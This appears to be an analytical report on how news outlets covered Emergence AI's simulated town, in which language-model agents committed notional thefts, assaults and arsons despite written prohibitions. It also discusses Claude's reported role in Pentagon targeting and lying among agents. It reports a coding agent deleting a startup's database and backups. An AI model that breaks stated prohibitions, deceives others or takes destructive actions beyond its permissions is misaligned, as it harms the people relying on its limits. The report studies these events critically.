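- **Google** made a successful submission and then withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that an internal ethics review came first.
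- **Anthropic** submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

Anthropic's bid is less contradictory than it looks, since a program that translates a person's orders can leave the decisions with that person. But the later phases of the contest extend to finding and engaging targets, The Decoder notes, and there translating orders is harder to separate from making decisions. Some defence officials were also uneasy, and told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how the drones behave.

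These reports name companies but not the models used in the town, and the contest was for prototypes. They therefore don't support the phrase "already flying drones" as a description of May 2026. The Pentagon planned for the contest to last six months, so its last phases would have fallen in the summer, and language models may have moved closer to targeting since May.

#### Choosing targets

Modernity's claim has the most evidence here. When the United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post and The Guardian, reports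 that Maven includes Claude, and that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the Pentagon is reportedly also using AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal.

It is much less clear how much of this Claude did. Defense One (2026) objected to accounts that put Claude at the centre of operations, and described the chatbot as one part of the larger Maven system. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls Maven a program for combining data and supporting decisions. Claude may have drawn up lists of targets, or it may have summarised reports while other software found vehicles and buildings in the images. The public accounts support the claim that a system containing Claude proposed targets, but not the claim that Claude chose them.

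Maven also started with a different Claude model from the one in the town. The Pentagon began building Claude into Maven in late 2024, according to a Washington Post passage that the link blog skybrian quotes, and the town's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not exist then. The military may have upgraded later.

Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and he refused to drop the restriction. It was in Anthropic's contract terms and, Fortune (2026) reported, in safeguards built into Claude. Before Amodei's statement was published, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on X that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer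 (2026).

The two sides were therefore fighting over who sets the limits. Their dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open, but not that Claude already controlled one of its weapons.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons as one of its "red lines". The published contract wording is narrower. It forbids the system to direct such weapons "independently" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the scope of the ban depends largely on what the policy requires. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and that later changes would not loosen it.

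OpenAI also points out that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a reasonable argument about drones that must fly and fire without a connection, but it is less reassuring about choosing targets, which can be done at a desk far from the weapon.

American courts have since disagreed about how the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the department could stop buying Claude but could not label the company a "supply chain risk" and tell contractors to avoid it, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label on 25 September, with one judge dissenting. The rulings concern the government's powers over a supplier, not Claude's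 reliability in targeting.

#### Flight control

Drones usually rely on software other than large language models for steering. According to DroneDJ (2026), drones in a war zone face jamming and lost connections, so each drone in a swarm must carry enough computing power to act partly by itself. Large language models mostly run in data centres, and they are slow for an aircraft that has to correct its course many times a second.

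The US Air Force treats flight autonomy as a separate product from the aircraft. In June 2026 it gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets. Six other companies will compete to develop the autonomy software, according to Novelly (2026) in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

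Autonomous weapons are also much older than chatbots. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. "AI flies drones" can therefore be true even if the drones don't use a language model.

The same goes for a report from August 2026. In *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians*, Tangermann (2026) reported that Ukrainian commanders said fully autonomous Russian drones, piloted by an experimental AI system, were attacking civilians. If they are right, such weapons are no longer a future problem. The drones reportedly use Nvidia chips, but those chips run many kinds of AI, so they aren't evidence that the drones use a language model, let alone one from the town.

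Of the four companies behind the tested models, xAI came closest to flight control, through its work on the swarm contest. In May 2026, Modernity could have accurately written that the US military was using relatives of these models for analysis and in a system that proposed targets, and that some of the models' makers were competing to let soldiers command drones by voice. This is worrying regardless of what happened in the town.

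### Would the town's behaviour carry over?

The coverage implied that agents which burned down a simulated town might do something similar with real weapons. For that to follow, the military would have to use the same or closely related models, with similar instructions, tools and supervision. The behaviour would also have to carry over to military use, and everyone else involved would have to fail to stop it before it hurt somebody.

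The models are related, but that adds little support to the argument. Claude models have the best documented role in targeting, but Claude agents committed no simulated crimes among themselves. The agents that fought and set fires in the single-model worlds ran on Gemini and Grok. Linking the arson to the air strikes therefore combines the conduct of two companies' models with the military record of a third. Grok is the more worrying case because its world turned violent fastest and its maker took on the broadest role in the drone contest. But the town used a cheap variant of Grok, which may not behave like the flagship model.

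The town and the military settings have very little in common. The town's residents had to find credits or die, could pick arson from a list of tools, and had no human supervisor during the run. Klare describes Maven as supporting decisions that people make. OpenAI's contract cites a Pentagon directive that requires AI in autonomous weapons to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment.

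Human review can be required by the rules and still be cursory in practice. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams were presumably working at once, so this isn't how long anyone spent on each target, but at that pace approval could easily become a formality. If it did, the supervision would be more like the town's than the Pentagon's rules suggest.

Emergence AI's own data are evidence against the idea that behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Grok agents broke rules less than a tenth as often in the mixed-model world as among themselves, although the map, the tools and the general instructions were the same. Neither rate seems a sound basis for predicting behaviour in a military headquarters, where everything else changes as well. For the same reason, Claude's clean record in its own town is no evidence that Claude is safe inside Maven.

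A proposed target also causes no harm until a person or another program acts on it. In the town, by contrast, when an agent chose the arson tool, the platform carried out the action and started a fire.

However, an AI system could get people killed without "going rogue", by including a wrong location in a well-ordered list of targets. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish that any AI system helped choose the school, though Defense One notes that the strike deepened questions about AI.

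Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is about this kind of unreliability. The town's crime counts instead measure how often an agent chooses a forbidden action when it has the option.

There is still a decent case for taking the town seriously. Emergence AI told its agents in words not to steal, hit people or burn buildings, and in two of the single-model worlds they did these things hundreds of times. Military users also state limits in words. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon group that helped launch the drone contest, wants commanders to use plain language to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A language model would then have to interpret an order to stay away from a hospital and pass it on.

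If models sometimes treat a stated prohibition as one consideration among several, someone should measure how often they do before connecting one to a weapon. ThePrint's remark that nobody can be certain how agents will behave when left to run on their own is fair in this limited sense. That uncertainty may become more pressing, because the Pentagon's January AI strategy aims to use agents broadly across the battlefield, according to The Decoder.

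However, the town's prohibitions were unusually weak, because the same instructions also gave agents reasons to break them. A commander who tells a drone to avoid a hospital does not normally add reasons to hit it. Translating one order also has little in common with competing against rivals for credits for 15 days. The town was a survival game in which agents could commit arson, and Emergence AI did not design it to resemble a weapons system.

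A test relevant to weapons would give a model realistic orders that include constraints, use the software a military plans to use, and count how often a constraint is lost or altered before the order reaches the drone. It would also vary the safeguards. In his interview with Mishra, Nitta advised businesses to limit what tools agents can use, set clear permissions and keep people in charge. The town had almost none of these protections, so its results can't show how much difference they would make.

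## Fortune and the ranking of the models, late May to June 2026

Two weeks after the first reports, coverage shifted from what the AI agents had done to which company's model had done best. The shift is clearest in the American business magazine Fortune. On 28 May 2026, it published *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), which presented the results as a comparison of products. The rest of the headline is about the worst performer, Grok, which "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days".

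Angelo improved on earlier coverage by focusing on how differently the towns ended. Channel 4, Unilad Tech and Modernity had all opened with ten agents in a single town, which hid those differences. But the headline ranked Claude above Grok, and Akkil and colleagues did not design the study "to rank models for production deployment".

### Checking Fortune's report

Angelo gets most of the facts right. He explains that each simulation had ten agents under the same rules and gives the exact version of every model. He reports that Gemini's agents committed the most crimes, 683 in 15 days, so anyone who reads past the headline learns that Grok did not have the highest total. He also covers the GPT-5-mini world, which had two crimes and ended early, and notes that this was a simulation.

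He misreports the voting in Claude's world, writing of 332 votes "cast in favor of 58 proposals" and an approval rate of 98%. The 332 are all the votes, for and against. At 98%, about 325 were in favour and seven against. If all 332 had been in favour, the approval rate would have been 100%.

Angelo also says Claude's world had the highest rates of civic participation. That matches the company's May post, but in the June paper the mixed-model world has the highest raw participation. On average, fewer than six of the ten agents in Claude's world voted on each proposal.

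He tells readers that the Claude agents rarely disagreed and contrasts them with the "more deliberative balance" in the Gemini and Grok worlds, but he leaves out the company's judgement that the Claude world had become a rubber stamp. In the June paper, Akkil and colleagues treat 55–85% of votes in favour as healthy and anything higher as a sign of rubber-stamping. Without that judgement, the Claude world's 98% looks like another point in Claude's favour.

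The most important omission is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed-model world. They committed only three, so leaving them out did not make Claude look much better than it deserved, but it did weaken the article's argument. Angelo ends with the company's call for "formally verified safety architectures". A reader who has just learned that one model had no crimes could reasonably ask why a business should not simply buy that model. Angelo never gives the company's answer, which is that a well-behaved model may not stay that way among other models.

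He also doesn't mention that the agents had tools for punching, stealing and arson. He says the 120 tools let them "communicate, vote, manage resources, and plan, among other human-like behaviors", which makes the crimes seem like the agents' own idea.

Both of Angelo's quotations come from Emergence AI's own post. An independent researcher might have asked how much the numbers varied between runs, or why the agents had an arson tool. Angelo calls Emergence AI an "enterprise AI startup" but does not mention that it sells the kind of protection it recommends. Verdict described the company's business more fully.

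### From the town to the office

Angelo connects the study to the work of Fortune's readers, who run companies. He cites ServiceNow, an American business software company that offers an "Autonomous Workforce" of AI specialists that complete whole business processes without human help. He also cites a global survey by the consultancy Deloitte, in which only 21% of companies reported mature governance for the risks of AI agents.

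This inference is less of a stretch than the one to drones, because Emergence AI built its platform to study agents that run for weeks alongside other agents, and some businesses want to use agents that way. The Deloitte figure also points to a real gap, if companies are giving agents more freedom before setting rules for them.

However, Angelo overstates what the figure shows when he writes that most businesses expanding their use of the technology lack "proper guardrails". A company without mature governance may still restrict what its agents can open, spend or delete. The survey measures how companies rate their own management, not how often their agents misbehave.

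The comparison with ServiceNow has a similar gap. An agent that processes invoices does not normally have to win credits from its colleagues to stay alive, and its employer decides which tools it gets. A business could learn something from the town about the risk of giving agents harmful tools and relying on written rules to prevent their use, but not how an invoicing agent with a short list of permissions would behave, because none of the five worlds worked like that.

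### The reports around it

Other outlets told the story in much the same way around the same time. Gizmodo's headline began *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, and the rest was about Grok's "crime spree". In Britain, The Independent wrote that "Elon Musk's Grok" had destroyed the world, and IBTimes UK followed with *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*. Vice, an American magazine, made readers click to find out which chatbot had "destroyed everything".

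Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, also led with Grok. The Azerbaijani site Ednews used Anadolu's headline, *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*. Yeni Şafak's *Grok AI society collapsed in four days in Emergence AI experiment* (2026), which credits Anadolu, has much the same content.

Desmarais and Felton gave more of the background. Desmarais wrote *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* for the European broadcaster Euronews and named no models in the headline. Felton wrote *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World* for the science site IFLScience.

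The table compares eight reports. "Mixed-model finding" means the writer reported crimes by Claude agents in the mixed-model world, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Report | Headline, shortened | Model named in headline | Exact versions | Mixed-model finding | Outside voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelo, Fortune | "Claude was the safest—and Grok committed 180 crimes" | Claude, Grok | Yes | No | No |
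| Gizmodo | "Grok Oversaw a Crime Spree" | Grok | Yes | No | No |
| The Independent | "Elon Musk's Grok destroyed the world after just four days" | Grok | – | – | – |
| Vice | "This One Destroyed Everything in Just 4 Days" | None | – | – | – |
| Desmarais, Euronews | "AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse" | None | Partly | Yes | No |
| Anadolu's report, on Ednews | "Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days" | Grok | Yes | Yes | No |
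| IBTimes UK | "Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse" | Grok | Yes | No | No |
| Felton, IFLScience | "Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World" | Grok | Partly | Yes | No |

The Anadolu report is short but still presents the mixed-model finding as one of the study's most significant, so lack of space does not explain why some writers left it out. The report does overstate the finding by describing three offences by one agent as "theft, coercion, and other misconduct". Felton's "few violent crimes" is also too strong, because two of the three offences were thefts.

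Felton is the only writer in the table who clearly explains that the platform offered the agents arson and theft as tools. Gizmodo points out, sarcastically, that Emergence AI sells the remedy it recommends. A reader of both would understand the study better than a reader of Fortune's more sober account.

The six reports whose text is confirmed quote no independent researchers. They also include no comment from xAI, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and don't mention asking for one. None of the four companies is known to have responded publicly to the study.

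### How mistakes spread

Several writers relied on each other's articles and repeated mistakes from them. IBTimes UK cites Fortune and Gizmodo, and it repeats Fortune's error of "332 votes in favour". It dates the results to late May, when Fortune covered them, but Emergence AI published them on 14 May. It gives no source for the $7.3 million development cost it reports, and the company's post mentions no cost.

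Gizmodo reported that Claude's world passed 98% of its proposals, but Emergence AI's figure is the share of individual votes in favour. These measures can differ a lot because a proposal needed 70% support to pass, so one with 60% would fail.

Gizmodo also compared the experiment to the computer game SimCity and wrote that the models could create places such as libraries and police stations, but those buildings were part of the town from the start. *Research simulation*, a satirical piece by Riethmüller on the German technology site heise, makes the same comparison and the same mistake, so it probably drew on Gizmodo. It also reports two proposals in the GPT-5-mini world as two laws. According to Akkil and colleagues, the agents in that world cast no votes, so they can't have passed any laws.

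Still, Riethmüller jokes that Claude's near-unanimous town was either perfect or a kind of East Germany, which is closer to the company's "rubber-stamp" criticism than anything in Fortune. Another joke, that nobody obeyed the laws Grok's agents passed, may also have some truth in it. The Grok world added no articles to its constitution, but its agents may have made rules outside it. A writer for the games site Kotaku who browsed the world's records mentions an agent's diary about testing a new "punch reciprocity" law.

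Not every retelling made the story worse. The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily began with The Independent's report but also covered the rubber stamp and the mixed-model finding. It said that the figures came from representative runs and that the full paper and data were not yet out. Its one notable mistake was to credit Fortune with the argument that short tests miss long-term behaviour. That argument is Emergence AI's own, and Angelo does not make it, so attributing it to Fortune makes it look like an independent assessment.

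### Reach

A page headed "Emergence World" on CoverageBook, a service that public relations teams use to collect press coverage, lists 43 items about the study. The page has no named compiler. Fifteen of the items are in nine languages other than English, including Greek, Danish and Romanian. The list includes big general outlets such as BBC News Brasil and India Today, as well as investment newsletters and a Psychology Today blog.

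The number overstates the coverage in some respects. One listed newsletter's headline is about OpenAI and a mathematics problem, and a column in The Verge is about hackers who exploit chatbot "personalities", so the study can only have been part of those pieces.

The page also omits The Guardian, whose article was among the earliest, as well as Kotaku, IFLScience, IBTimes UK and the Indian broadcaster NDTV. It has nothing in Russian, Ukrainian or Chinese, although the Ukrainian site dev.ua retold Fortune's report in *Researchers launched an AI simulation of society*. The page shows how widely editors picked up the story, but it gives no reader numbers.

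The ranking also became lopsided in the headlines on the page. Of the 43 headlines, 15 name Grok. Eleven of those single it out for crime or collapse, sometimes with Claude as the good example, and the other four name all four models. Gemini's agents committed the most crimes, but Gemini appears only in the four headlines that name every model.

### Why Grok and not Gemini

Grok's world and Gemini's had almost the same average number of crimes per day. Few writers pointed this out, though the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported 46 a day for Grok and over 45 for Gemini in *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026). It still described Grok's town as a total collapse and Gemini's as crime-ridden but lively.

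No editor has explained the choice of Grok, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The best-supported one is that Grok's town died out early. Kotaku almost says this outright, noting that Grok had only the second-highest number of crimes, while Gemini had the most but its town lasted the full 15 days. Gizmodo makes a similar point and calls Grok's result "basically the worst of all worlds".

Extinction alone can't explain the focus on Grok's town, because the GPT-5-mini world died out too. Its agents committed two crimes and then ran out of energy, which is strange but not very dramatic. Gemini's town had plenty of crime but no deaths. The mixed-model world had both crime and deaths, but three of its agents survived. Only Grok's town combined heavy crime with complete extinction, and its lifespan of about four days was short and memorable. Most of the Grok headlines mention the four days in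 some form. Gizmodo converted the company's "~4 days" to 96 hours, which makes the estimate sound more precise than it was.

The combination also encouraged writers to assume that the crimes caused the deaths. Kotaku listed "murder" among the events. One newsletter on the clippings page wrote that Grok "killed a whole town", and IBTimes UK mentioned a viral Instagram video making the same claim. Agents could not murder each other, but theft may have hastened some deaths, since a robbed agent had fewer credits for recharging.

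The link to Elon Musk, who founded xAI, probably made the story more attractive. NDTV's *What Happens When AI Runs Society?* put his name in the headline, and so did The Business Standard's *AI experiment puts Musk's Grok in charge*, which retold The Independent's article. Kotaku's writer asked what Musk was feeding the chatbot. But the coverage did not depend on his name, since Angelo's article does not mention him and only one of the 43 headlines on the clippings page does.

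Earlier scandals are another likely reason, because a town that burned within days fitted what many readers already believed about Grok. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had attacked Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". According to Asia Business Daily, The Independent's article on the simulation mentioned that episode and a later scandal over sexualised images made without people's consent. Gizmodo called the model "known for lacking guardrails".

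Grok's earlier scandals make the result easy to remember, but they don't help explain it. The "MechaHitler" posts appeared the week xAI launched Grok 4, months before the version used in the town existed. They were also posts on a social network, whereas the town's agents had instructions from Emergence AI and a list of crimes they could commit.

Some writers saw each town as reflecting the company behind its model. Maravegias (2026), in *In an AI Simulation Cage Match, Can There Be a Winner?*, an essay for the culture site Pajiba, found it hard to believe that the developers had not designed the models to behave this way. Grok's behavior did not surprise her, given the state of X, and she explained the deaths in the GPT-5-mini world by calling ChatGPT a "yes man".

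These explanations are too easy to produce after the fact. If the ChatGPT town had had 98% approval, "yes man" would have explained that even better. Maravegias also suggests that Claude's agents may have behaved well because Claude tends to notice when someone is testing it. This explanation is better because researchers could check it, but Emergence AI did not design the study to do so.

### What the brand names conceal

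"Claude", "ChatGPT" and "Grok" each cover models of different sizes and prices. ChatGPT is strictly an app, and the town's OpenAI agents ran on GPT-5-mini, one of the small models OpenAI sells to developers. The Grok and Gemini agents also ran on economy versions, while the Claude agents ran on the mid-size Sonnet. No agents ran on Haiku, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line.

Akkil and colleagues describe their four models as "cost-tier-matched", which overstates the match. In one reviewer's experience, the Sonnet model was close to the best Anthropic offered at the time. *Grok 4.2 vs. Sonnet 4.6*, the reviewer's hands-on comparison from February 2026, found no major difference in everyday chat between Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6.

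Claude's larger size probably gave it some advantage, though how much is unknown, because larger models are generally better at following long instructions and keeping track of a task for days. Size doesn't explain everything, since the three economy models also behaved very differently from each other, with two crimes in one town and 683 in another. But the mismatch in size weakens the claim that Anthropic's technology is safer than its rivals'. A fairer test would have compared Haiku with the other companies' economy models, or used the flagship model from every company.

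The versions also matter because they go out of date. Desmarais called Grok 4.1 the "latest" model, but the February reviewer was already trying Grok 4.2. Most other reports gave the full version names somewhere in the text, which is enough for a specialist. But a general reader has no reason to know that "Fast" or "mini" means a cheaper model, and none of the writers in the table explained it. Gadget Review's *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society* warned of similar systems "heading to your workplace", where the version offered might be different.

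### Was Claude the safest?

Fortune called Claude the "safest". In the May post, Akkil and colleagues made a narrower claim about one town, crediting Claude with the "strongest social stability". Claude's town did come first on crime and survival together, by a wide margin.

The June paper scores the towns on eleven indicators, and Gemini's town did better than Claude's on several. In Gemini's town, 94% of the buildings had visits from at least three agents, compared with 88% in Claude's. Gemini's agents also tried more of the tools, published more public posts and declared more relationships with each other, and their votes fell in the range Emergence AI considers healthy. More writing is a poor reason to prefer a town with 111 arsons, but these results show that which town is "best" depends on what someone wants from a group of agents.

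Honesty is the measure that bears most directly on safety. The June paper, which came out too late for Angelo to use, found that Claude's town had the most confirmed lies about credits. This counts against the ranking, but less than the totals suggest, because Claude's daily rate was close to Grok's. Claude's agents told 18 such lies in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, and Grok's told four in about four days, or roughly one a day. In the mixed-model world, Gemini agents told ten of the twelve confirmed lies of all kinds, and Claude agents told none.

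The company could confirm only lies that left a trace in its records, so the true numbers may be higher in every town. On this evidence, Claude's agents were no more honest with each other than Grok's were, though they committed far fewer crimes. "Safest" is defensible if it means the least theft, violence and arson in one simulated town, but a business choosing a model would also need to know about the lying.

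## Coverage in Russian and Ukrainian, May to September 2026

Fortune's ranking of the models quickly reached Ukrainian readers, but the Russian-language outlets used other sources. Only three such outlets are known to have covered the study: the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog in May, the Ukrainian magazine Focus in June and the television channel Pyatyi Kanal (Channel Five) in September. Only Pyatyi Kanal is in Russia, so this sample is too small to generalize about Russian media coverage. Other outlets may also have covered the study, for example state media or technology sites such as 3DNews and SecurityLab.

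### ForkLog and the company's post

ForkLog publishes in Russian and English. The English version of its report, *AI Agents Resort to Arson and Crime in Virtual World* (2026), appeared on 18 May, ten days before Fortune's article. It links to Emergence AI's post and cites no other news outlet.

ForkLog went to the original source and reported that Claude agents obeyed the law among themselves but turned to intimidation and theft alongside other models, a finding that Fortune later left out. It also reported the company's conclusion that safety depends on the whole "ecosystem". Readers could not yet know that the finding about Claude was based on three acts by one agent, because the company published that number only in June.

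The report's one factual mistake is saying that GPT-5-mini's agents committed no crimes, when they committed two. It also tells the story of Mira and Flora right after giving Gemini's 683 crimes, without naming the couple's town, so most readers would assume they lived in the Gemini world. It mentions that agents could use tools but not that these included theft and arson.

ForkLog's English version reworded some quotations from Emergence AI's post, even though the post was written in English. Mira's "only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence" became an "act of autonomy preserving integrity". Most likely someone translated the post into Russian, and another person or a program translated it back into English without checking the original. The new wording makes Mira sound more principled, since "integrity", unlike "coherence", can mean honesty.

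Modernity went from the town to drones, and ForkLog ended its article with a company's lost data. It reported that in April the coding assistant Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the startup PocketOS's main database and all its backups in nine seconds. ForkLog didn't explain the connection, but the comparison is sensible because in both cases an agent had the means to do damage and used them. The incident doesn't support the idea that agents pick up bad habits from their neighbours, since ForkLog mentioned only one assistant. It is also a reason not to read too much into the ranking, because Cursor was running on a larger relative of the model that came out best in the simulated town.

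The article probably had little influence, at least in English. ForkLog's data record for that version lists 276 views.

### Two Ukrainian retellings of Fortune

The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua apparently published its version on 28 May, the same day as Fortune, judging by the timestamp in the article's URL. The article follows Angelo closely and repeats his mistake about 332 votes in favour. It attributes 180 crimes to Grok in the headline but 183, the company's figure, in the text.

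Some of dev.ua's explanations go beyond the available evidence. It says GPT-5-mini's agents "simply forgot" to look after their own survival. Their instructions stated in capitals that they would die without energy, and Emergence AI has not shown that forgetting was the problem. The site's English version also changed the company's "formally verified safety architectures" to a "formally validated security architecture". Ukrainian has one common word, *безпека*, for both safety and security, so that change is easy to explain. Replacing "verified" with "validated" is a more serious error, because engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification and "validation" for checking that it does what its users need. Emergence AI's proposal is about verification.

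The summary is faithful despite these minor flaws. Readers of dev.ua would learn roughly what Fortune's readers did, including that the victims in Grok's town were AI agents.

On 24 June, the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA published *П’яти моделям ШІ дали «покерувати світом»* (2026), roughly "Five AI models got to run the world". The headline continues, in English translation, "Grok destroyed humanity, ChatGPT itself".

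Emergence AI simulated no humans. All ten agents died in Grok's town and in GPT-5-mini's, but the headline describes the first outcome as the end of humanity and the second as ChatGPT destroying itself.

### How ten agents became humanity

In its May post, Emergence AI reported that all the agents in Grok's world were dead after about four days. Angelo wrote in his headline that Grok "went extinct within 4 days", again referring to the agents. But he opened by asking readers to imagine "a world run by AI agents", and described each simulation as "governed by a different AI". Since governments normally govern people, someone reading quickly or in translation could suppose that the models ruled a population of simulated humans.

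InternetUA says in its second paragraph that under Grok "humanity died in 4 days" (translated from Ukrainian) and credits this to Fortune. Angelo had written that Grok's agents went extinct, so the error enters the chain here. InternetUA then invites readers, in nearly the same way as Angelo, to imagine a world run by AI agents. Where Angelo asked whether such a world would be safer or more dangerous, InternetUA answers that, according to the research, humanity in it "risks dying quickly" (also translated).

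InternetUA says the researchers wanted to know what would happen to "our planet" and calls the towns simulations of "the real world" (both quotations translated). It never mentions that each town had only ten residents.

The two Ukrainian sites use nearly the same sentence to say that Claude's simulation was the only one to preserve order and the entire population. The dev.ua article specifies the "entire population of agents", while InternetUA has only "the entire population". Because the InternetUA article mentions "humanity" a few paragraphs earlier, readers will naturally think of people.

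InternetUA may have copied the mistaken reference to humanity from another site, pravdatutnews.com. The article's text credits Fortune, but a line at the bottom names pravdatutnews.com as the source.

Focus had also mentioned humanity in a headline a week earlier. On 17 June, it published a Russian-language article by Kitova (Китова, 2026), *Что произойдет, если ИИ захватит власть* ("What will happen if AI takes power"). The headline adds that humanity "will last no more than four days" (translated from Russian). Kitova worked from a Daily Mail article, not from Fortune, and her text correctly says that all ten agents died. Her headline goes further than InternetUA's by turning the death of ten programs into a forecast about real people.

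| Date | Report | What happened in Grok's town, or would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Emergence AI | All ten agents died after about four days |
| 28 May | Angelo, Fortune | Grok "went extinct within 4 days" |
| Probably 28 May | dev.ua | Grok "died out in 4 days" |
| 17 June | Kitova, Focus | Headline: humanity "will last no more than four days" (translated). Text: all ten agents died |
| 24 June | InternetUA | "Grok destroyed humanity" (translated) |

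Nothing suggests that InternetUA copied Focus. InternetUA gives Fortune's rounded figure of 180 crimes for Grok's town, while Kitova's article in Focus gives a breakdown that InternetUA doesn't have. The two writers could easily have exaggerated the English headlines independently. The Independent's version survives in a Newswav repost titled *Elon Musk’s Grok destroyed the world after just four days*, and one more careless change would turn that into the destruction of humanity.

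A few words can prevent the misunderstanding. Root Nation's *Five AI Cities*, an English-language article on a technology site, describes an empty city with "No human residents".

### What Focus added

Despite its headline, the Focus article contains details that many calmer reports lack. Kitova says Grok's agents committed 71 thefts, six arsons and 106 physical assaults. These add up to 183, the company's total, which suggests the breakdown is right. She also explains that agents could get energy through crime as well as through work and civic duties, which means the designers had built crime into the town as an option. She calls Claude's democracy stable but rather bureaucratic, a milder form of the company's "rubber-stamp" criticism.

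The breakdown lists only six arsons in Grok's town and 111 in Gemini's, which corrects a common impression of Grok's town. Even allowing for Grok's shorter run, arson happened mainly in Gemini's town. Grok's agents mostly hit and robbed each other.

### Pyatyi Kanal and the survival motive

The report from Russia came on 21 September, four months after the study, when Pyatyi Kanal published Satarov's article *Огонь, кражи и насилие*, or "Fire, theft and violence", on its website (Сатаров, 2026). The rest of the headline is a promise to explain why AI agents began breaking prohibitions "for the sake of survival" (translated from Russian). Satarov credits an article from the American science site Live Science, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, which has the same motive in its headline.

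The article itself is much more careful than its headline. Satarov describes the 683 crimes in Gemini's town as *условные*, which literally means "conditional" but here means "notional", or crimes only within the simulation. He explains that there were five parallel worlds with ten agents each, and gives the models' exact names. He also reports that the rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but that the agents still had tools for them. Fortune did not report this, and it is probably the most important fact for judging the crime figures.

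Satarov also puts Flora and Mira in the mixed-model world, which is almost certainly correct. He leaves out the romance and writes only that the two set fires together and that Mira later voted for its own removal. His account is more restrained than most coverage that summer, which focused on lovers and suicide.

The headline's explanation is less convincing. Theft could help an agent survive, because stolen credits paid for energy, but fights and arson brought in no credits. In Gemini's world, the town Satarov features, fights and arsons made up 618 of the 683 crimes, so thefts were at most about a tenth. The survival motive fits Grok's world better, since thefts there were nearly two fifths of the total by Kitova's count. But Satarov, unlike most writers, reports no results for Grok.

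This explanation fits GPT-5-mini's agents even less well. All ten were running out of energy, yet they committed only two crimes between them, so needing credits was evidently not enough to make an agent steal.

Satarov ends with a warning from unnamed experts that the results "cannot be considered a forecast" (translated) of how AI will really behave. They say such simulations help to find possible failures, but conclusions require repeatable experiments and an explanation for each change in behaviour. Emergence AI's May post met neither requirement, since it gave figures from one run per world and made no causal claims about the models.

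This warning is more useful than the headline, but it comes in the last paragraph. The page's counter showed 29 views on the morning of publication, so few people may have seen either.

### Drones, weapons and politics

None of the reports by ForkLog, dev.ua, InternetUA and Pyatyi Kanal connects the experiment with drones or weapons, even though Russia and Ukraine are fighting a war in which both sides use drones heavily. Satarov's article does not mention drones, though the list of latest news beside it included a headline reporting that Russian air defences had destroyed 244 Ukrainian drones overnight.

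The simplest explanation for why the four reports leave out the line about drones is that their writers used other sources. None of the reports cites Channel 4, Modernity or ZeroHedge, which spread the line. ForkLog used the company's post, which doesn't mention weapons. dev.ua and InternetUA retold Fortune, whose writer was interested in offices. An editor may have deliberately avoided the subject, but there is no evidence of it.

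The four reports also don't present the study as a story about American technology or a rivalry between countries, though InternetUA calls Emergence AI an American company and ForkLog places it in New York. None of them mentions Elon Musk, whose name helped draw readers to the Grok story in English.

InternetUA comes closest to discussing politics. It attributes to the researchers the conclusion that AI could influence public opinion, business and "even state policy" (translated). It also describes a "positive scenario" in which AI provides order, justice and zero crime. Only zero crime has any basis in the results, since Emergence AI did not measure justice.

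dev.ua was the only one of the four to pass on the company's call for formally verified systems, in its altered wording. InternetUA reduced the remedy to a general appeal to put safety first, and ForkLog and Satarov proposed none. Their readers therefore got the crimes without the sales argument, though none of the four reports mentioned that Emergence AI had something to sell.

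## Incident records and later assessments, June to November 2026

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included news reports about the town in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects press reports of harm from AI to inform policy. The monitor lists the simulation twice, both times as an "AI Incident", the label for events in which AI caused actual harm.

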